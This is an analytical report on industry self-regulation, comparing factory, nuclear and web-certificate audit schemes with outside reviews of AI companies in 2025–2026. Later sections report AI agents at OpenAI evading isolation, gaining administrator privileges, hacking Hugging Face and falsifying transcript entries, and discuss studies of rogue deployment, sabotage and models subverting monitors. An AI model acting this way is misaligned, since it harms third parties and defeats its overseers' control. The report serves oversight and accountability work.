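In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year agreement to inspect the brands' suppliers and get hazards repaired. The full inspection and repair programme had to include factories that made at least about 65 percent of each brand's Bangladeshi production.

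Under the Bangladesh Accord, brands funded factory safety inspections, and independent engineers carried them out. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* lists public disclosure of every factory, inspection report and repair plan among the main parts of the agreement. The plans included deadlines, so a worker or journalist could look up a factory and see that it had missed the deadline to replace a locked gate.

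A factory that refused to make repairs could lose all the brands in the agreement as customers. The brands could face penalties too, because the contract was legally binding and the unions could take them to arbitration, as they did with two brands in 2016. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord’s binding arbitration process scores legal win* reports that a tribunal in The Hague allowed the cases to go ahead. Both brands later settled, one for $2.3 million.

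By 2018 the Accord reported that factories had fixed more than 80 percent of the hazards found in its first inspections. This is the programme's own count, though outsiders could compare it with the published plans. It measures repairs rather than lives saved. We can't tell from these figures how much safer the Accord alone made the factories, because big accidents are rare and, after Rana Plaza, the government and a rival group of mostly American brands also began inspecting factories.

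There is better evidence that pressure from customers can change a factory. For *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, Laura Boudreau worked with clothing brands and 84 Bangladeshi factories. In 41 of them, chosen at random, the brands enforced a legal requirement to have a safety committee of workers and managers. Those factories complied with the law more than the rest and did better on measures of physical safety. However, the experiment did not test the Accord's published inspections.

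The cost of repairs is a fair complaint against the Accord. In a survey described by the LSE, factory managers said they had to pay for expensive safety work without loans or other help. When brands insist on safer factories but pay the same price for clothes, their suppliers bear most of the cost.

The agreement has lasted. It began with 40 brands, and 300 had signed its international successor by September 2026, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The successor also covers Pakistan.

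### Nuclear operators' confidential reviews

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year. Its members aim for standards higher than the legal minimum. About every two years, a team visits each plant for around two weeks, watches people work and gives the plant an overall score from 1 (the best) to 5. The team includes experienced staff from other operators, who know what a well-run control room looks like.

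INPO does not publish its scores or reports. The plant's chief executive gets the report, and the chief executives of all the operators learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare. The operators' mutual insurer considers the scores when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can read INPO's reports. A campaign group sued the NRC for copies of some of them, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep them secret, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them.

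These readers have a strong financial reason to act. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, US law makes every reactor owner contribute, with a maximum of more than $100 million per reactor. A chief executive's company can therefore lose a lot of money because of another company's carelessness.

Even so, private criticism was not always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC ordered it to shut down in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the plant's owner a scathing report, and the owner's two top executives left in early 1988. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice chosen to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

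King and Lenox also report that Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO, thought it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Rees credits this partly to the NRC, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The available figures fit this view but do not prove it. US reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and nearly 90 percent in 2000, and unplanned emergency shutdowns became much rarer. But over the same years the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and changes in electricity markets gave owners more reason to keep their reactors running.

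Every operator belongs to INPO, so members can't be compared with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this problem is common in industries with few companies. Neither INPO nor the NRC stopped years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

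### DigiNotar and the public certificate logs

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends it a certificate, a file in which an issuer vouches that the site belongs to the bank. Every browser has a list of trusted issuers. Traditionally, any issuer on the list could vouch for any website, so one careless issuer put everyone at risk.

The Dutch certificate issuer DigiNotar had passed audits by PwC against a European standard. In the summer of 2011 a hacker broke into its systems and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar noticed in July, cancelled the ones it found and told the public nothing. An outside security check then concluded that DigiNotar had cancelled them all, but the one for Google was still valid. Somebody used it to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. The attack came to light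 in late August, when an Iranian user asked on a Google forum why Chrome was showing a warning.

Investigators from the security firm Fox-IT found that one weak administrator password gave access to all the servers DigiNotar used to issue certificates. The servers had no antivirus software, and the company's public websites ran outdated programs. A serious attempt to break in would probably have exposed these flaws. But the standard set out policies and procedures for issuers, and an auditor could confirm that DigiNotar met much of it without trying to break in.

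The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists within days, which made its certificates useless, and it was bankrupt by the end of September. Removing DigiNotar ended the danger from one issuer but didn't help anyone find false certificates from the others. Engineers at Google therefore designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can see which certificates an issuer has created.

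A log has to be hard to falsify, since a dishonest operator might delete an embarrassing entry. Software calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, for each certificate. It then combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains for the whole log. Changing or deleting any old certificate would change the final hash, which others have already recorded. To prove that a certificate is in a log of n entries, the operator only has to supply about log₂ n hashes, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

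Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates from public issuers unless they come with proof that a log has accepted them. An issuer can still create a false certificate, but Chrome will reject it unless the issuer logs it where the real website's owner can find it.

The logs had already exposed a much larger issuer than DigiNotar. In 2015 Google found a certificate in the logs that Symantec had created for Google's website without permission. Symantec at first admitted to 23 improper test certificates, but further searches turned up many more. After other problems emerged in 2017, the browser makers decided to gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business. Symantec had auditors too, but the logs let outsiders check its account of what had gone wrong.

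The logs help people find false certificates, but only if somebody checks them, and nobody has measured how many attacks they have prevented. They also leave a lot of power with a few browser makers. Google runs a browser, many of the most visited websites and its own certificate issuer, so other issuers have to trust it to judge them fairly.

### What the better programmes share

| Programme | Who checked | What the public could see | Who could punish a bad result | Evidence about results |
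|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | The companies themselves | Plants' emissions, because the law required it | The association, which expelled nobody | Members did no better than non-members, and perhaps worse |
| TRUSTe | TRUSTe, relying mostly on the sites | The seal | TRUSTe, which rarely did | Sites with the seal were twice as likely to be untrustworthy |
| SA8000 at Ali Enterprises | A subcontractor | The certificate | RINA and the nonprofit, which acted only after the fire | One disaster |
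| Bangladesh Accord | Independent engineers | Reports, repair plans and deadlines | Brands and arbitrators | Factories fixed most hazards, by the programme's own count |
| INPO | INPO staff and people from other plants | Nothing from INPO | The regulator, the insurer and other chief executives | Reactors became more reliable, with no comparison group |
| Certificate logs | Auditors and anyone who reads the logs | Every logged certificate | Browser makers | Outsiders found false certificates |

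In the last three programmes, people other than the company and its paid certifier could examine what mattered, such as the building, the control room or the certificate itself. Somebody outside the company could also penalise it for failure. King likewise says that effective programmes have outside pressure on their members, clear and impartial evaluation (often by third parties), and a way to revise the rules.

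Having a punishment in the rules was not enough. The chemical association could expel members, and TRUSTe could withdraw its seal. But TRUSTe lost a fee whenever it did so, while a browser maker gets no fee from the certificate issuers it trusts. The brands in Bangladesh also had a reason not to drop a dangerous factory, since doing so could delay their deliveries, but the unions' right to take them to arbitration offset it.

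This pattern comes from only a few well-known cases that differ in many other ways, so the evidence for it is weaker than a controlled comparison would provide. In an experiment in Gujarat, factory auditors reported more honestly when the factories no longer chose or paid them, which supports part of the pattern. Financial auditing in the United States also combines company-paid auditors with outside inspection and penalties. In the Facebook assessments, by contrast, a regulator received the full reports, but the assessor relied on the company's account of its controls.

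### Do the findings have to be public?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) doesn't publish the scores it gives plants. If its reviews have made plants safer, INPO is the best example of how an audit can be useful even when outsiders can't read its findings. Operators may speak more openly to reviewers when they know that newspapers won't print what they say, and terrorists can't use an unpublished report to plan an attack.

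But INPO's reports reach people who understand them, can act on them and would lose money or their jobs by ignoring them. INPO's confidential reviews also supplement public oversight by the NRC, which publishes its own inspection reports on every plant.

The White House accord offers AI companies the same confidentiality but lacks most of the other features. Only a committee of the company's own directors has to see the auditor's report, and no law makes one AI company pay for another's stolen weights. Publishing the main findings would at least let customers and journalists put some pressure on the company. A company with good reasons to keep the findings secret could instead give the full report to an insurer that covers its losses and a regulator that can stop it from releasing a model.

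If the industry sets up its own standards body, as the administration's task force may allow, the same test would help show whether it resembled INPO or the early Responsible Care. A body that collected signed self-assessments and never expelled anyone would add little, even if its codes sounded demanding.

AI companies could also copy the certificate logs by putting a hash of each finished audit report in a public log, along with the auditor's name and the dates covered. Nobody could read the report from the hash, but a regulator who later received a copy could check that the company hadn't altered it. The company could still leave a bad report out of the log, so the method would work only if customers refused to rely on unlogged audits, as Chrome refuses unlogged certificates.

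### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The accord has six signatories, far fewer than the roughly 1,500 companies in King and Lenox's study. Members of a small group can pressure each other more easily, as nuclear operators do. However, King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between those operators. OpenAI is unlikely to welcome a review team from Google, whose staff could learn about more than OpenAI's security.

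Having few companies also makes it hard to tell whether audits work. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of six companies has a 10 percent chance of a theft every year and that good audits would cut this to 5 percent. The chance of at most one theft across all six companies in five years would be 18 percent without audits and 55 percent with them. Five years with at most one theft would therefore be only modest evidence that the audits had helped, even if the companies discovered and reported every theft.

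Failures of AI security might be harder for outsiders to detect than failures in other industries. Government figures showed how much chemical plants polluted, and a false website certificate has to appear on the internet before it can fool anyone. But a spy who copies model weights can use them in private for years, and no public database will let an outsider check an AI auditor's conclusion about theft the way Edelman checked TRUSTe's seal.

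AI systems change much faster than buildings or reactors. An engineer who inspects a factory's fire doors can expect to find them in the same place next year, and a reactor may run for decades on one basic design. An auditor who followed INPO's two-year cycle would miss several generations of AI models.

Inspectors in Bangladesh could list hazards and set deadlines because building codes already existed, and people mostly agree about what a safe fire exit looks like. RAND's experts, however, disagreed about what would stop a foreign intelligence service. Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for how AI companies work with outside assessors as nascent, and note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An auditor can already list problems and set deadlines for an AI company's ordinary controls, such as access lists and approval rules. For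 defences against the most capable attackers, the auditor will first have to persuade readers that the criteria are right.

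## How outside reviews inside AI companies have been run

For several years, outsiders have tested AI models before release, usually without seeing much of the companies that built them. In 2026 some of them began working inside the companies, where they could read internal records and question staff. How much a reader can conclude from one of these reviews depends on who took part, what they could see and for how long, who set the limits, who paid, and what they could publish.

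### Testing before release

Outside teams have tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Governments joined this testing through voluntary agreements. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and found two new ones. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the center at first thought attackers couldn't use them. After further analysis, it built an attack that worked about half the time. If it had stopped sooner, it might have reported the flaws as harmless.

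The UK AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic to study how AI models behave. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of how models might act when helping with safety research inside an AI company.

Some companies have let outsiders test the version they meant to release. OpenAI said in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final candidates for launch. Testers can also decline to reach a conclusion. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its model assessments, shows in two entries for 5 February 2026 that Apollo assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex but declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo was right to publish the refusal, because readers might otherwise have assumed that nobody had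 asked it to assess the model.

In 2025, METR carried out a review that was closer to an audit. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning secretly working against the people using it in a way that contributes to a catastrophe. METR reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every step. But a reviewer who mainly examines a company's argument depends on the company to include the facts that count against that argument.

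### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's next review covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The companies also shared private information, such as how they used these models in their own work, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

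The main question was whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without the knowledge of the people in charge. METR split this into whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity. Its staff tested the models and surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how one reviewer spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining himself as a hostile model and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment unnoticed. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-made summary, reports that METR also analysed 44 documented incidents of misbehaviour.

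METR concluded that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. Though cautiously worded, this conclusion was unfavorable to the companies, which is some evidence that they did not control it.

The publication terms were also fairly good. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the public report. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A customer choosing between the four companies would still probably learn more from the private reports than from the public one.

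The review covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published it on 19 May, 64 days after that period ended. If each company made an average of one material change a month, there was about an 88 percent chance that a given company had made at least one in those 64 days. OpenAI's situation did change before publication. The company later said that on 8 May its agents first tried to get around restrictions in the way that led to that summer's hacking incident.

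### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR called for outsiders to investigate such incidents, and OpenAI agreed to let METR examine this one.

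Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* under their own names. They reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and files, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and many recognised that it was outside the tasks they had been given. The investigators concluded that the main goal was to find out how OpenAI would score the test, whereas The Decoder had described it as stealing test solutions.

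On 29 July, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six were similar to ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, including what the agents did, why, and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior. That question could help a company shift the blame, but it was reasonable to ask because some of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

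OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. They worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, and they pointed out that this set was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and gave them a much larger set on the last visit. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files.

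The investigators then checked the new set for gaps by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that agents in the set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. An auditor would run the same kind of test on a log of weight transfers. If the investigators had left after two days as planned, they would have had to rely on OpenAI's selection.

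The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also shut off from its own researchers. They also had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't retrieve it themselves. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was small.

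Many transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but admitted that they might not have noticed if it had. Relying on a model to summarise evidence against itself is a reason for caution, but the investigators could not have covered nearly as much without it.

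METR took no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 of the free computing credits OpenAI supplied. That amount is within the range that Brundage and colleagues expect an entire audit to cost at the lowest assurance level.

OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could publicly describe the scope and terms of their work, but the company could redact any other non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the published report, while the private report contained more than 100. It also removed some details about how the main model was trained and used. The published report discloses this and states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

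Wijk and colleagues were unusually frank about the pressure on them. They wrote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in. They acknowledged that this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their conclusions. Their disclosure helps readers see that the report's tone and emphasis need the most caution. Cotra was blunter in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and called the incident a major warning shot.

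### OpenAI's report on the same incident

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. It was 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the investigators' report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but it covered much more of the incident.

| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Formally 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards | From the first signs on 8 May to public disclosure on 21 July |
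| Agents' reasoning and cooperation | The main subject | Covered more briefly |
| How staff responded to early warnings | Outside the agreed scope | Described |
| Whether the planned fixes are adequate | Outside the agreed scope | OpenAI's own plan |
| Outside check | The investigators were outsiders | The security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers helped validate key findings |

The investigators therefore looked closely at about one week of an episode that lasted more than ten weeks. OpenAI said it began the formal period on 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator privileges on one of its internal systems. The investigators had no mandate to check whether a model had gained such privileges earlier.

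OpenAI itself reported the facts that reflect worst on its management. Its monitoring raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, made some repairs, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later, and OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July. It concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

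OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but on these points readers have only its self-assessment. No independent reviewer has publicly answered the questions a customer might ask first: why staff let the test continue in June, who knew about the earlier misbehaviour, and whether the new controls would have stopped it. The investigators had access to some people who could have helped answer them, but had agreed not to assess the matter.

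The investigators' scope also excluded whether the incident was part of a pattern. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Readers cannot use the investigators' report to confirm or rebut that allegation.

### The promise of employee-level access

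After the incident, Anthropic said it would bring in independent evaluators with the same level of access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same. Such evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months, are now usually called embedded assessors.

Altman's phrase "employee-like access" could mean several things, because a company's employees don't all have the same access. METR offered a more precise version in October. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wanted reviewers ideally to have access to code and computer systems comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. An auditor could test that by comparing the reviewers' permissions with the employee's.

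In a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system it uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they used its devices, which never left the building. They found several flaws. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

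The public learned much less from this review than from the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI received 61 pages, while everyone else got a short summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose any redactions on their own. They said they expected future work to be more transparent. Both reviews took place at OpenAI and overlapped by almost two weeks, so the difference in what readers learned came more from the contracts than from how much OpenAI trusted the reviewers.

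### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He thought the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

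Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. In an open letter, the three fired researchers warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

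OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private, but said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI agreed with the letter's main recommendations and said it was about to sign contracts with outside assessors.

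The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the report and OpenAI's comment that the misconduct went further.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a person whose job is to explain an incident to METR might honestly think the arrangement covers a document while the company thinks it doesn't. Whichever side is right, the dispute may make engineers in later reviews wonder whether it is safe to answer an assessor's questions about a problem they know of. A company could reduce that fear by giving its staff written rules on what they may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

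### Four assessors and what they examine

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against the people who run them, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the inner workings of models.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
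| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

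Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about its models: that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's controls, that demanding tests do not lead them to subvert those controls, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that their written reasoning would reveal any attempt. Each claim could turn out to be false, so this arrangement is the closest of them to an audit. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer.

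METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and test versions of the model saved at different stages. OpenAI acknowledges that this review is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have also provisionally agreed on another review of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

Transluce has six weeks for its review at OpenAI. The two organizations hope to follow it with a second review of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would see how test results affect decisions to release a model. The second review would be more valuable, because a company can run excellent tests and then ignore the results.

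Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly meant to help OpenAI improve its models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi quotes most of these terms, thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might still sell itself to OpenAI one day, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

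Apollo has a weaker tie to OpenAI through their joint research on models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. That experience is useful, but if Apollo ends up judging methods it helped develop, it should say so in its report.

### Interviews, attestation and redaction

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It may interview only employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

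The chance of uncovering a problem depends on who chooses the interviewees. Suppose that 10 of 200 employees know about a serious problem and that Apollo interviews 20 people. If Apollo picks them at random, there is about a 66 percent chance that at least one of them knows. If the company picks them and wants to avoid the subject, the chance is zero, even if Apollo interviews 100 people. Apollo's right to suggest names helps only if it already has some idea whom to ask for. A better rule would let the assessor choose some of the interviewees at random and require the company to explain each refusal.

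Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with staff unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in March. Apollo could check the logs for a gap and report it if it found one. Without access to those logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to formally attest to the shutdown. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it could not report the shutdown.

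A rule like this is reasonable, because the engineer might be wrong and an assessor shouldn't publish gossip. But it also gives the company a say over a kind of evidence that ordinary auditors routinely use.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It agreed not to do either simply because the information is unfavourable. This promise is important but hard to enforce, because almost everything Apollo sees is confidential, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality as the reason for removing an embarrassing document. Readers will depend on Apollo's right to explain how each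 redaction affects its conclusions.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Von Arx compared the assessors' position to that of an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no Slack.

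Balesni recalled that in the week he left, he heard outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access, and wondered why they had to after Altman's public promise. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the work and gave each assessor different terms. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms it describes match those the assessors announced.

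OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for the claims under review.

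Reuters has reported that AI companies worry assessors might take secrets to a rival. To limit this risk, OpenAI could let assessors search Slack on its own devices and premises, as it did with internal code in the summer pilot.

This first phase falls short of employee-level access in the ordinary sense. An employee studying a training run could ask a colleague about it without the company's permission. The assessments can still be useful. Transluce can probably judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests without reading anyone's messages. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, but he still considers the four groups good choices.

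Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Broad access matters most for this check, because staff who skipped a required test are unlikely to record it in an official document but may well have mentioned it to a colleague.

OpenAI can more easily defend its claim that the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, which doesn't mention employee-level access.

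### What the other signatories have arranged

Anthropic announced its plan for embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, but OpenAI seems to have been the first to do it, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Anthropic has allowed other reviews in the meantime, including METR's assessment, published on 5 November, of how much Anthropic's use of AI speeds up its development of new models. NPR reports that the finding of a significant acceleration worried people in the field and led to calls for regulation. As with the Frontier Risk Report, a reviewer with inside access produced a finding that was uncomfortable for the company.

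Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report, which METR finished months before the two companies signed the accord. METR lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon as companies with which it has run trial risk assessments. The list does not include Nvidia or SpaceX, but either may have hired another reviewer without announcing it, and the December deadline for hiring an auditor has not yet passed.

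METR carried out or helped with most of the reviews described here, so it has more experience than any other group. But a blind spot in its methods could affect what the public believes about several companies at once. Having Apollo and Transluce examine related questions at OpenAI is a useful check on that risk.

### Which of these were audits?

None of the completed reviews was an audit in the full sense. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report came closest, because METR judged a specific written claim. The Hugging Face investigators had good evidence but no criteria, since their job was to find out what had happened. Most of the others evaluated how models or safeguards behaved. Apollo's work could become an audit of alignment if it reaches a clear conclusion, backed by enough evidence, on each of the four claims.

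None of these reviews was designed to test whether an outsider or an employee could steal a company's model weights. The table lists what a reader can learn from each one. For the four assessments that OpenAI announced in November, it lists plans instead of results.

| Review | Scope | Dates | Findings made public | Reviewers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government test of ChatGPT Agent | Security of one product | July 2025 | OpenAI's account | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Evaluation |
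| Anthropic's sabotage report | The company's argument about one model | 2025 | METR's review | METR | Review of a self-assessment, close to an audit |
| Frontier Risk Report | Risks from internal AI agents at four companies | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Joint report, with separate private ones | METR | Evaluation |
| OpenAI monitoring pilot | Monitoring system as it stood by 21 July | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Short summary of a 61-page report | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | Evaluation |
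| Hugging Face incident | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour | Evidence mostly from 7 to 13 July 2026 | 91 pages, with redactions explained | Three named people, no fee, about $400,000 in credits | Investigation |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Four months | Two reports planned | Six Apollo staff | Possibly an audit of alignment |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | First phase agreed in November 2026 | Still to come | METR | Evaluation |
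| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with eight more hoped for in early 2027 | Nothing about internal-only models | Transluce | Evaluation |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Inner workings of models during training | Continuing | Some lessons and findings | Goodfire | Closer to consulting |
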